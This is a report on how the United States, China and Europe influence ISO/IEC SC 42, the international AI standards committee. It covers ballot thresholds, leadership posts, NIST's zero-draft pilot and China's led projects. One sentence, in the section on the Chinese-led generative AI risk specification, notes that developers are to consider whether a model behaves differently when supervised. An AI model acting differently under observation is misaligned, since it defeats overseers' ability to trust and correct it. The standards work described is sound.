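# National influence in the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards (SC 42): the United States, China and Europe

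## How countries take part and vote in SC 42

SC 42 is the committee that writes international standards on artificial intelligence for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies in Geneva. It is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee where ISO and IEC handle information technology, and its full name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. JTC 1 decided to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and the committee first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). It works on subjects including terminology, data quality, and the trustworthiness, testing and governance of AI systems. It also advises other ISO and IEC committees whose subjects, such as medical equipment or machinery, now involve AI.

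The members of SC 42 are countries, each represented by a single national body, such as ANSI for the United States, SAC for China, DIN for Germany and BSI for the United Kingdom. A national body can join as a participating member (P-member), which has a duty to vote, or as an observing member (O-member), which receives the documents and may comment. ISO counted 31 P-members and 16 O-members in December 2020. A later list had 39 P-members.

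SC 42's standards are voluntary, but they can become binding once policymakers refer to them in regulation (Fort 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). Even without regulation, a customer can write a standard into a contract, or an auditor can certify a company against it. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are also to base their own technical rules on international standards where they fit. So wording that a few dozen experts settle in SC 42 may appear years later in the laws or purchasing terms of countries that had little part in writing it. Fort also notes that ISO and IEC do not set their own agenda. A country that wants a standard has to propose it, find people to write it and win the votes.

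### From a company's expert to a national vote

An engineer who wants her AI company's way of testing models to become part of an international standard starts in her country's mirror committee. This national committee follows SC 42's work, decides the country's comments and votes, and names its experts. If it backs her, the national body registers her as an expert in one of SC 42's working groups, which draft the standards.

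In a working group, an expert formally speaks for herself. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, the procedural rule book that ISO/IEC (2026) issued in a new edition in July 2026, experts act "in a personal capacity" and not as delegates of the national body that appointed them. ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026), a notice from the board that oversees ISO's technical work, still treats it as normal for experts to bring stakeholders' interests into the group, provided they do so in the spirit of building consensus. The group does not vote by country. A national body may appoint as many experts as it likes unless the committee sets a cap, so at this level a country that can pay for many well-prepared people has an advantage over one that sends a single volunteer.

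When a draft leaves the working group, it goes to the national bodies. An expert from the group is then one member of her country's mirror committee, which has to combine the views of all its members, perhaps including her competitors, into one national position. Some countries have separate organisations for ISO and IEC, but in a joint committee such as SC 42 they send one delegation and cast one vote. At meetings, only the head of delegation or someone the head formally names can cast it.

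Under the Directives, delegations should settle their positions before the meeting and not raise substantial new comments there, because other delegations would have no chance to consult at home. A mirror committee that cannot agree, or has no expert on the subject, is advised to abstain. But a P-member that misses a ballot gets a reminder and, if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, drops to O-member status for at least a year.

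Organisations other than national members can also take part. ISO lists 26 in its closest category of liaison with SC 42, including the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI. They cannot vote, but they can appoint experts, comment on drafts and propose new standards.

### One standard, ballot by ballot

JTC 1's committees used to have their own supplement of extra rules. The 2026 edition of the Directives, in force since 5 October 2026, replaces that supplement (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). All the thresholds below come from that edition.

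ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, is an example of how a project begins. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019 and approved a justification study in April 2020. That October, it approved the project plan and gave the work to working group 1. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

Under the current rules, a new project begins with a ballot on the proposal. The proposer supplies at least an outline of the text and nominates a project leader. P-members have twelve weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. For the proposal to pass, two-thirds of those voting must approve it and, in a committee the size of SC 42, at least five of the P-members in favour must also commit experts to the work.

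The working group then writes a draft. A project editor, if the committee has appointed one, enters the changes that the group agrees on. The result goes to the national bodies as a committee draft, normally for eight weeks of comment. The chair then judges, without a ballot, whether the P-members have reached consensus, and if in doubt can rely on a two-thirds majority of the P-members that vote. The chair can also skip the committee draft if the experts already agree on the text.

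The next stage is the draft international standard, also known as the enquiry draft. Every national body, whether or not it belongs to SC 42, has twelve weeks to vote on it. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, including those from O-members and bodies outside SC 42, are negative. A draft that passes and needs no technical change goes straight to publication. If the comments lead to technical changes, a final draft usually goes to a six-week vote under the same two thresholds, and after that nobody can change the technical content.

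Abstentions do not count in any of these ballots, and neither do negative votes without reasons. A vote against a new proposal needs a written justification, and a vote against a draft needs technical comments. A national body may not vote yes on condition that the text changes. If it wants changes badly enough, it votes no and lists them, and the committee has to respond to every comment and make every attempt to resolve the objection. Many negative votes are probably meant to start a negotiation over the text.

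A technical specification is easier to approve than a full standard. SC 42 can publish one when a subject is still developing, or when a draft has failed as a full standard. Only P-members' votes count, and approval requires two-thirds of them, with no one-quarter limit on negative votes. A technical report, which contains information but no requirements, needs a simple majority.

A project is automatically cancelled if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a full international standard can get one extension of up to a year.

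### What 39 votes can do

Suppose that all 39 P-members vote yes or no, and that no other national body votes.

| Ballot | Votes needed in favour | Negative votes that stop it |
|---|---|---|
| New project | 26, at least five with experts committed | 14 |
| Draft or final draft international standard | 30 | 10 |
| Technical specification | 26 | 14 |
| Technical report | 20 | 20 |

If 39 votes are cast, a standard needs at least 30 in favour to pass. The two-thirds rule requires only 26, but that would leave 13 against, and the one-quarter limit on negative votes allows no more than nine.

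The United States and China each have one of these votes. Even if they voted together, they would need eight other countries to block a draft standard and 28 to approve one.

Small differences in voting can decide whether a draft passes the one-quarter test. A draft with 29 votes in favour and ten against fails. If one O-member adds a yes vote, the ten negatives are exactly a quarter of 40, so the draft passes. It also passes if one of the ten opponents forgets to attach technical comments, because that vote is not counted and the negatives fall to nine out of 38. Abstentions make a draft easier to block. If twelve of the original 39 voters abstain, seven negative votes are enough instead of ten.

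Ten to thirteen negative votes defeat a text as an international standard. The committee can put it out again as a technical specification, which ranks lower, and the same number of negative votes is then too few to block it.

European national bodies held about half the places on the list of 39. If 19 of them voted alike, they could defeat any draft standard, new project or technical specification with votes to spare. They would need the support of eleven other national bodies to pass a full standard, seven to pass a technical specification and one to pass a technical report. Blocking a standard would not require all 19 to take part. The record of a single SC 42 meeting, in October 2024, includes delegates, officers or votes from ten European countries: Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

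Votes may be counted differently on projects that SC 42 shares with another committee through a joint working group. According to the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), in joint working groups between ISO committees, only the lead committee's P-members used to count towards the two-thirds majority, while the partner committee's members counted only in the one-quarter test. In June 2026 ISO's technical board decided to pool the P-members of all the committees involved, counting each country once. If ISO applies this to joint subcommittees like SC 42, a country that sits only on ISO's language and terminology committee, for instance, would get a full vote on the natural language processing standards that the two committees write together.

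### Consensus on paper and in Versailles

ISO and IEC say they work by consensus, which they define as general agreement reached by trying to hear every side and settle conflicting arguments. Agreement need not be unanimous, but there must be no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group among those affected.

The committee's leadership decides, case by case, what counts as "sustained" and who counts as "important". An opponent must state the objection at a minuted meeting and maintain it. The leadership must then hear the objection and try in good faith to resolve it, but it doesn't have to succeed. It can record the opposition and proceed, and the opponent can appeal. Sustained opposition has no bearing on the formal ballots on drafts, where only the vote count matters.

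ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), from the October 2024 meeting in Versailles, gives a rare view of how countries vote because it names those that dissented. SC 42 adopted 34 resolutions at the meeting. Twenty-one were unanimous, which the committee's convention presumes unless the text notes otherwise. Four drew only abstentions, and SC 42 adopted the other nine despite objections. The United Kingdom objected six times and the United States four.

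Nearly all the disagreement was about what work to take on. Six of the resolutions were requests for a ballot on a new standard or technical specification, and countries objected to five of them. The most disputed was a proposal for guidance on the quality of data that generative AI produces, with an Indian expert as the nominated editor. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, and Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg and Switzerland abstained, but the proposal went ahead. The remaining objections were to a technical report on data profiles and to extra time for three slow projects. No country opposed the appointment of any convenor.

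The resolution shows that four national bodies, two of them from countries with very large AI industries, could not keep a proposal they opposed off the ballot. It is limited evidence of majority rule, however, because such a resolution needs only a simple majority and only opens the proposal ballot. The four objectors could still vote no in that ballot, where approval required two-thirds, which may be why they did not press their objection.

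The European bodies did not always vote together in the Versailles record, and no more than two of them objected to the same resolution. When SC 42 sent a Chinese-led proposal on describing machine learning models to ballot, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, while Austria, France, Luxembourg and Sweden abstained and the other European bodies went along. Only France opposed the report on data profiles. Brazil abstained on all six new proposals, as the Directives advise for a country without a settled national view.

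### Who holds the posts

Between ballots, a handful of office-holders run the committee.

| Post | Holder |
|---|---|
| Chair | Wael William Diab (United States), until the end of 2027 |
| Secretariat | ANSI (United States) |
| Working group 1, foundational standards | Ireland, 2025–2027 |
| Working group 2, data | United States in November 2024; reportedly China by December 2025 |
| Working group 3, trustworthiness | Ireland, 2025–2027 |
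| Working group 4, use cases and applications | Japan, 2025–2027 |
| Working group 5, computational approaches | China in November 2024 |
| Joint group on testing | United Kingdom, 2025–2027 |
| Other joint groups (health, functional safety, language, conformity assessment) | Japan, Italy, France and Switzerland in November 2024 |

The table's entry for working group 2 is uncertain. ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed an American, David Boyd, as its convenor in November 2024. The Versailles plenary appointed convenors to several groups for the next three years, but not to working group 2. The report of a Chinese convenor dates from a year later. For joint groups, the table gives only SC 42's convenor, since some partner committees also appoint one.

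The chair, secretariat, convenors and project editors must all set aside their national positions. The chair has no vote but judges whether consensus exists, decides when a draft is ready for ballot, and chooses the next step after the result. The secretariat prepares the agenda, circulates documents and, when comments on a committee draft come in, proposes whether to revise the text or send it forward. Any two P-members who disagree with such a decision by the chair or secretariat can force a discussion at a meeting. A convenor leads the drafting in a working group, serves three-year terms with no limit on reappointment, and can bring in a guest expert for up to two meetings. The project editor maintains the text but must follow the group's instructions.

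Holding the convenorship of working group 2 did not give the United States control over what the group recommended. Under its American convenor, the group recommended both the Chinese-led proposal on describing machine learning models and an Indian-led one on removing personal identifiers from training data, and the United States then objected to both in the plenary. A convenor may still influence the order of discussion or the wording of a compromise, but resolutions like these would not show it. Ireland holds the convenorships of two of the five main groups, which gives it a place in the drafting far out of proportion to its single vote.

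The secretariat also nominates the chair, which helps explain why countries compete to hold the secretariat. A chair may serve up to nine years, and Diab has led SC 42 since its first meeting in 2018, so the post should become vacant when the current term ends in December 2027. The new Directives encourage secretariats to look for candidates outside their own country, a change that ISO (2026) presented as supporting more balanced international representation. ANSI will still choose the nominee, and two-thirds of the voting P-members of JTC 1 will have to approve the choice.

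## The United States: the secretariat and an industry-led approach

ANSI has held SC 42's secretariat since the committee began. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, reported that ANSI eventually won the post in a "hotly contested" election. They thought the post mattered because bodies like SC 42 often lack the staff and expertise to manage all their own work, which leaves the secretariat to guide it. As a consolation to China, in their reading, SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing and its first chair was Wael Diab, then a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei.

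It is unclear what China gained from Diab's appointment. A chair has no vote, and the committee's records list Diab under the US national body, not the Chinese one. Under today's rules, the secretariat nominates the chair. If it also did so in 2018, ANSI itself nominated a Huawei employee. ANSI may have done this as part of a bargain, but Ding and colleagues do not describe one. Diab and Heather Benko, the ANSI employee who manages the committee, later accepted the Eicher Leadership Award for excellence in standards development at ISO's 2023 annual meeting in Brisbane (ANSI, 2026).

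### Companies and agencies behind one vote

ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, relies on the US mirror committee, INCITS/Artificial Intelligence, to work out the American position on AI standards. The committee belongs to the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) lists as the administrator for SC 42. A separate INCITS group on big data works out the American position for SC 42's working group on data.

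Any organisation or individual can join INCITS by signing an agreement and paying a fee, and a small company gets the same vote as a large one or a government agency, according to INCITS's *Where IT all begins*. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists more than 40 participants for 2024. They include Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as companies better known for other products, such as John Deere, Lockheed Martin and Visa. Five federal agencies took part: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Food and Drug Administration, the National Security Agency, and the departments of State and Homeland Security. The list also includes two universities and a non-profit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The committee's officers that year came from Google, Microsoft, Accenture and a smaller firm, CertientAI.

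Futurewei, Huawei's US subsidiary, is on the same membership list as the National Security Agency, though the list is too old to show whether Futurewei is still a member. INCITS is open to foreign-owned companies, and Nokia, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric also took part through American subsidiaries, so Futurewei's membership was not an oversight. As one of 40 members, Futurewei was unlikely to change the outcome of a national vote. It probably gained more from hearing American positions, and the arguments for them, before they reached SC 42.

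The federal government is in a similar position. If each member has one vote, five agencies cannot outvote the companies. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that coordinates federal work on standards, accepts this. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST, 2024) calls the government "just one among many participants" in a system that the private sector leads. This arrangement brings in engineers who know the products, but it leaves gaps where no company sees a reason to send one.

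### The 2023 strategy

Such gaps were one concern of the White House's *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), which covered AI along with fields such as semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum computing. The Biden administration gave several reasons why American companies stay away from standards work. Their technology may not be ready, or they may fear exposing intellectual property. Some prefer to spend the money on nearer-term goals, and newer companies may not know about the work. The number of standards organisations had also grown faster than the American workforce able to take part in them. The United States held 10 percent fewer posts in ISO in 2021 than in 2016.

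The administration also accused China of using investment and economic pressure to win support for its proposals, steering work towards organisations where it has the most influence, and promoting standards through proxy companies to dominate markets. It gave no examples or sources for these charges. The figure for ISO posts has a source, but it covers all of ISO and is weak evidence about AI, where the United States held both the secretariat and the chair.

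The strategy had four objectives, divided into eight "lines of effort".

| Objective | Lines of effort |
|---|---|
| Investment | 1. More federal research funding; 2. Support for standards on risk, security and resilience |
| Participation | 3. Fewer barriers for the private sector; 4. Better communication between government and industry; 5. More influence for the United States and like-minded countries in running standards bodies |
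| Workforce | 6. Training for new standards experts |
| Integrity and inclusivity | 7. Cooperation with allies; 8. Broader participation, including from emerging economies |

The government itself had created some of the barriers. Export controls can restrict what a company may disclose in a standards meeting, and the Commerce Department had revised a rule in 2022 to allow companies to release some technology and software in those meetings. The administration also considered shortening visa waits for foreign experts so that more meetings could take place in the United States. It did not propose taking the US vote away from the private sector.

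### What the government paid for

The implementation roadmap, the White House's *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, followed in July 2024. Many of its immediate actions were preparatory, with agencies asked to track their existing programmes, hold listening sessions and look for opportunities in future budgets. They had to pay for these actions from existing funds, and longer-term measures that needed new money depended on Congress.

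The most concrete result so far is a Standardization Center of Excellence run by ASTM International, a standards organisation. NIST announced a $15 million award for it in October 2024, but most of the money was conditional. *Center of Excellence for Advancing Standardization for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Leaman, 2025) gives the terms as up to $6 million for the first two years and up to $3 million a year for three more, if Congress provides the money and the centre passes its annual reviews. HigherGov's grant record, *70NANB24H334*, shows just under $6 million committed at the start.

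About 200 people attended the centre's first workshop in May 2025. By June 2026 the centre had published online a first version of an information hub and surveys of standards work in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. It was still developing introductory training modules and a tool for judging whether a technology is ready for standards, according to *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards* (Evans and Leaman, 2026).

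NIST also has two smaller programmes. One supports proposals from its own staff for work on international standards, and grew out of an increase in NIST's 2023 appropriation. The other offered universities up to eight awards of up to $95,000 each in 2026 for courses on standards, according to ANSI's *Standards Education* (2026).

These sums are modest and must cover other technologies besides AI. The $210 billion request for federal research and development cited in the 2023 strategy was for the whole government, and nearly all of it was for purposes other than standards. The new programmes mainly pay for information, training and preparatory research. They do not provide a permanent group of experts for SC 42's working groups, to which countries can send as many people as they can afford.

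### New reasons for the same work

NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards was based on an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. The plan sorted subjects into three tiers by how ready they were for standards. Terminology, testing methods, risk management and incident response were urgent and ready. Energy use, test datasets and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard) needed more scientific work first. Methods for interpreting how an AI system reaches its outputs needed the most groundwork. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST was still presenting the same three tiers in March 2026, in slides titled *The International AI Standards Landscape*.

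The government's stated reasons for taking part in standards work have changed more than the work itself. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and "counter authoritarian influence". NIST counted 31 actions in the plan for it to lead and 15 for it to support, across all its work on AI, but this count does not show how much money came with them.

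In 2023 the White House planned to share information on standards with the European Union through their joint Trade and Technology Council, but in June 2026 Evans and Leaman listed EU regulation as a concern alongside Chinese investment, because European standards written to support it could disadvantage American companies. A dispute with Europe could hurt the United States in SC 42, where the European bodies together have enough votes to block any full standard.

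Both administrations kept the principle that industry leads. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical, so SC 42's standards can enter American regulation or government purchasing. The law does not require private companies to follow them, and American companies have a domestic alternative in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. NIST has published comparisons of the framework with various standards, and some standards cite the framework.

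### NIST in the drafting groups

In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed 14 SC 42 projects to which it contributes, counting a series on AI testing as one. They span all five main working groups and three of the joint groups. Some concern basic concepts, such as an amendment adding generative AI to SC 42's terminology standard. Others cover synthetic data, the reliability of AI systems, teamwork between people and machines, and red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it). NIST marked itself as editor of only one, a common data format for reports of AI incidents. The list shows where NIST's experts are active, but not how much of their wording ends up in the final standards.

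One of the 14 is ISO/IEC TS 25568, a Chinese-led specification on the risks of generative AI. NIST contributes to it, although NIST officials list Chinese influence among their concerns. Contributing is consistent with that concern, because if the United States stayed out of the working group, it would lose its best chance to change the text and have only a single vote on the result.

NIST has also asked other Americans to help "form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work". It may want them because SC 42 adopted every resolution that the United States opposed at the 2024 Versailles meeting. Such coalitions are slightly at odds with the 2024 roadmap, in which the White House wrote that its talks with other governments were not meant to encourage bloc voting. Outsiders may find it hard to tell a coalition from a bloc, since both end with several countries voting the same way.

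NIST's most original effort is a pilot called "zero drafts". People involved in AI standards had repeatedly told NIST that they needed some standards as soon as possible and that the drafting needed a much wider range of expertise. These demands conflict because consulting more people usually takes longer. NIST is trying to meet both by doing much of the consulting and writing before the formal process begins.

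NIST first chooses a topic and narrows it down. It then publishes a concept note or an outline, and uses the comments it receives, in writing and at listening sessions, to write a full draft. When the text has reached an advanced stage, it goes to a standards organisation through the normal channels. NIST offered four topics:

- public documentation of AI datasets and models
- testing and evaluation
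- technical measures against the risks of synthetic content
- concepts and terms for the parts of AI systems and the people involved with them

By March 2026 it was working on two of the four and turning its outlines into draft text.

A small company or a university researcher can comment on a zero draft without joining a committee or travelling to its meetings. The United States would supply the text that other countries then amend, which is usually a better position than proposing amendments to another country's text. But a zero draft sent to SC 42 would have no special status. It would presumably need the support of the US mirror committee and then have to pass the usual ballots. The process can shorten the drafting but not the ballots that follow.

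Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 as director of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), three months after taking over. It was the center's second change of leadership in three months, according to MeriTalk, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Despite its name, CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, mainly evaluates advanced AI models and makes testing agreements with their developers. It has some part in standards for advanced AI, but another branch of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, coordinates the government's participation in AI standards and runs the zero drafts. There is no sign that the turnover affected SC 42, whose secretariat and US mirror committee are both outside the government.

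### Why experts cooperate when governments do not

*Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) found that technical experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations. It found governments much less willing to agree on common ethical standards in international organisations. The study explains the difference by who an organisation's members are, the issues it works on, and the "games" its members play.

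A game in this sense is a situation in which each side's best choice depends on what the others do. If two companies want their products to exchange data, each would prefer its own format, but both lose without a common one, so they have a reason to compromise. But two governments that disagree about surveillance may be content to keep disagreeing.

Von Ingersleben-Seip describes the empirical analysis as preliminary and says that it supports all three variables. However, their effects are hard to separate. If experts mostly discuss technical questions and governments mostly discuss ethical ones, the cooperation could result from who is taking part, what they are discussing, or both.

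SC 42's experts also work on questions that are not purely technical. In 2018 JTC 1 wanted the committee to cover social issues such as algorithmic bias, and Ding and colleagues expected serious disagreements as a result. SC 42 has nonetheless published a standard on how organisations should manage AI, and American and Chinese experts are now both working on the risks of generative AI. This suggests that cooperation depends a good deal on who takes part, and not only on whether the subject is technical. The evidence is not conclusive, because a management standard can leave the most divisive ethical choices to the organisation that uses it.

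The votes in Versailles do not fit this pattern as well. The United States objected to a Chinese-led proposal on describing machine learning models, one of SC 42's most technical subjects. It also opposed an Indian-led proposal, and the resolutions do not give the objectors' reasons. Doubts about the proposals, or about taking on more work, would explain these objections at least as well as rivalry with China.

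The Action Plan fits the other half of the finding, that governments are reluctant to cooperate. It also brings the rivalry into the standards bodies, where the experts have so far cooperated. But the State and Commerce departments cannot order a vote against a Chinese proposal in SC 42. They would have to persuade the companies in INCITS, some of which may want the standard.

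## China: state planning, expert numbers and the standards it leads

In China, the state organises work on AI standards, whereas in the United States companies lead it. The national body, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), belongs to the State Administration for Market Regulation. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, provides the secretariat for the mirror committee, SAC/TC 28/SC 42.

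Companies still do much of the drafting. China's mirror committee had 602 enterprise members and 62 expert members in July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, follows Chinese standards work for European organisations. The American mirror committee listed a little over 40 participants in 2024, but the figures are hard to compare because the Chinese committee mainly writes national standards. The Chinese committee set up 12 of its 27 working groups in 2024, and ten of those 12 cover industrial applications of AI. Another group, for fundamental and international work, handles much of the committee's work with SC 42.

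Foreign companies play a small part in this. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) noted that Siemens was the only foreign company to help develop the first two parts of China's national standard on large language models.

### Which plans are official

"China Standards 2035", which foreign discussions often treat as a published plan, was a research project that SAC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering began in 2018 to prepare a national strategy. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the official document, the National Standardization Development Outline, in October 2021. It covers all industries and sets goals for 2025 and 2035. One target for 2025 was to convert at least 85 percent of international standards into national ones, whether China or others had developed them.

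China's mirror committee mainly follows AI guidelines that the industry ministry issued in 2024. Under these, China was to publish at least 50 national and sector standards on AI and take part in developing at least 20 international ones by 2026. The second target is easier to meet than it may appear, since a country can take part by sending an expert to a working group.

China had probably met the domestic target well before the deadline. In July 2025, SESEC counted 83 national and 53 sector standards as published. In its December report, SESEC described the same 83 national standards only as "identified" for the national system, so some may have been unfinished. By then the system had grown to 344 existing and planned standards, 64 more than in July.

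### Seventy-eight standards, eleven of them in SC 42

In November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. A year earlier, SESEC listed only eleven Chinese-led projects in SC 42, six published and five in development.

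Most of the gap comes from the scope of the regulator's count. Its figure covers all of ISO and IEC, and 15 Chinese technical bodies worked on the 49 sector standards (Wang, 2026, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, "China leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards"). Even if all eleven SC 42 projects are among the 29 foundational standards, the other 18 came from outside SC 42 or began after SESEC's count.

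The total of 78 also includes unfinished work, and the regulator did not say how many were finished. *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* ("Are Chinese-led AI standards in use overseas?"), a 2026 article in People's Daily Overseas Edition, gives some of the regulator's examples. The first part of a series on predictive maintenance, which uses AI to anticipate faults in industrial equipment, had already been published. But a standard on AI models for running cities, with experts from 16 countries, had only just become a formal project.

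SESEC's shorter list shows what China has led in SC 42 itself:

| Document | Subject | Type | Status, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5259-4 | Process for managing data quality | Full standard | Published 2024 |
| 5392 | Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | Full standard | Published 2024 |
| TS 4213 | Assessing how well machine learning classifies | Technical specification | Published 2022 |
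| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical specification | Published 2024 |
| TR 24372 | Overview of computational approaches | Technical report | Published 2021 |
| TR 17903 | Overview of machine learning computing devices | Technical report | Published 2024 |
| 25623 | Describing machine learning models | Full standard | In development |
| 4213 | Measuring performance on four kinds of task, including classification | Full standard | In development |
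| 25872-1 | Adding knowledge to pretrained models | Full standard | In development |
| TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Technical specification | In development |
| TS 42112 | Making model training more efficient | Technical specification | In development |

Only two of the six published documents are full international standards, and two are technical reports, which contain no requirements. The five newer projects are more ambitious. Three are full standards, and one of these appears to turn the 2022 specification on classification into a broader standard.

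The United Kingdom and the United States tried to keep the project on describing machine learning models off the ballot in Versailles. By July 2025 SESEC was listing it as approved, so the two countries had also failed to stop it in the formal vote.

### Counting experts

The number of Chinese experts also needs careful interpretation. In a television report by Wang and Cao (2026), *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* ("China leads the first international standard proposal on governing generative AI"), Sun Wei, an official at the market regulator, said China had nearly 400 registered experts in AI work across ISO and IEC, and 155 registrations in SC 42.

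Sun used the ordinary Chinese word for people for the first figure. The second figure, 155, is in *renci*, which counts occasions rather than people, so an expert who joins three working groups may count three times. In July 2025, SESEC had counted 106 individual Chinese experts in SC 42, including 23 recruited in 2024. If that number has stayed the same, each expert has about one and a half registrations on average, but the 155 may also reflect new recruits.

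Registration figures also don't show who does the work. SC 42's working group on trustworthiness held 41 online meetings between April and October 2024, according to its Irish convenor, Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*. The group cancelled two meetings on the robustness of neural networks because it had received too little material. When contributors are this scarce, a few engineers whose employers give them time to write can matter more than a large number of registered experts. China may well have such engineers, but the registration figures can't show whether it does.

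The regulator also reported that Chinese experts lead two working groups, or 40 percent, which supports SESEC's earlier report that a Chinese convenor had taken over the group on data. The percentage is correct for the five main groups, and Ireland has the same share. SESEC also counted six joint groups, and including them would lower China's share to two in eleven.

### The specification on generative AI risks

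Chinese officials mention ISO/IEC TS 25568 more than any other Chinese-led project. The regulator calls it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. That may be true, but "governing" is a strong word for a guidance document, and SC 42 already had more general standards on AI risk.

SAC's original proposal form from April 2024, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, names Qing An of the Chinese company Alibaba as project leader. SAC argued that existing standards lacked objectives, risk sources and controls specific to generative AI, and did not settle who was responsible for each risk.

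SC 42 then held an internal ballot on whether to put the proposal to a formal vote. Filip reported that twenty-three countries voted in favour, six voted against and eleven abstained. The proposal began with China, but when the formal ballot opened in October 2024, the form named SC 42, whose secretariat is American, as the proposer. It listed ANSI's Heather Benko as the contact and An still as project leader.

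If the formal vote had split in the same way, the proposal would have passed easily, with 79 percent in favour. The same split would also approve a full standard, but narrowly, since two more votes against would defeat it by taking the negatives above one-quarter. Defeating a technical specification, which SAC had requested from the start, would take six more votes against.

The early outline, in ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, has organisations start with eight objectives. Some, such as fairness, privacy and security, are familiar from other AI guidance. Others concern severe risks, and developers should consider whether a model makes it easier to obtain knowledge about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and whether it might behave differently when people supervise it. Organisations would then look for the sources of risk at each stage of a system's life,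 estimate how likely and serious the harm is, and choose controls.

The outline's most commercially important idea may be how it divides responsibility for malicious users. It treats them as hard to manage at the level of the model and gives more of that task to the companies that run platforms, services and products. It also describes holding any one party accountable for what such users do as unreasonable. This division would benefit companies that release models for others to build on, such as Alibaba. But Alibaba also runs a cloud platform, so it would take on some of the responsibility.

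According to another passage, generated content should "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a foreign reader could see the passage as an attempt to put Chinese content controls into an international document. The same outline includes a call for content that reflects "various preferences in society" and a warning against locking in one set of values. The outline was a starting point, and experts from other countries, including NIST's, have since worked on the text. Checking whether the phrase about mainstream values is still there would be a better test of Chinese influence than looking at who leads the project.

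The work is about nine months behind schedule. SAC planned a committee draft for August 2025 and publication for January 2027, but the draft went out for comment on 8 May 2026, according to the project's catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026). If publication slips by as much, the specification will appear in about October 2027.

### Why China may not adopt its own specification

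In December 2025 the Chinese mirror committee discussed a national standard on the same subject. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, were also contributing to TS 25568 and had used its framework for their draft. SESEC reported that this raised the question of whether China would adopt the international text. An Alibaba Cloud expert said the text's technical content was unlikely to apply directly in China. The drafters expected to change so much of it that the result would not count even as a modified adoption.

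Most of the Chinese experts supported the plan, and many wanted to publish the national standard before the international one, hoping for an early regulatory framework and a first-mover advantage at home. They had practical reasons to write their own text, since China already regulates generative AI and its national standards help companies comply. For example, the three national standards on large language models support the rules on generative AI services and synthetic media.

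A year later, Jia Yijun of CESI told People's Daily Overseas Edition that Chinese companies could apply the international specification directly in product development, content review and compliance. This fits the drafters' plan, because a company can use voluntary guidance that its government has not adopted. But if the two texts differ, a company selling only in China has little reason to follow the international one.

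China has treated other SC 42 standards in the same way. Its national standard on assessing AI risk management, published in October 2025, takes the description of the process from SC 42's risk management standard but adds a new grading model. SESEC classed it as neither an adoption nor a modification. By July 2025, the mirror committee had adopted two important SC 42 standards that are not on the list of Chinese-led projects, one on terminology and one on AI management systems.

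### The data quality standard in Europe

Fan Kefeng, CESI's vice-president, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, the Chinese-led standard on data quality, and that it had become an important technical reference for assessing compliance with EU rules on AI.

European catalogues support the first half of the claim. CEN-CENELEC's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025) shows that CEN, one of Europe's regional standards organisations, approved the text as a European standard on 18 May 2025. DIN's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* lists the German version as current. However, CEN is a private association of national standards bodies and is not part of the EU.

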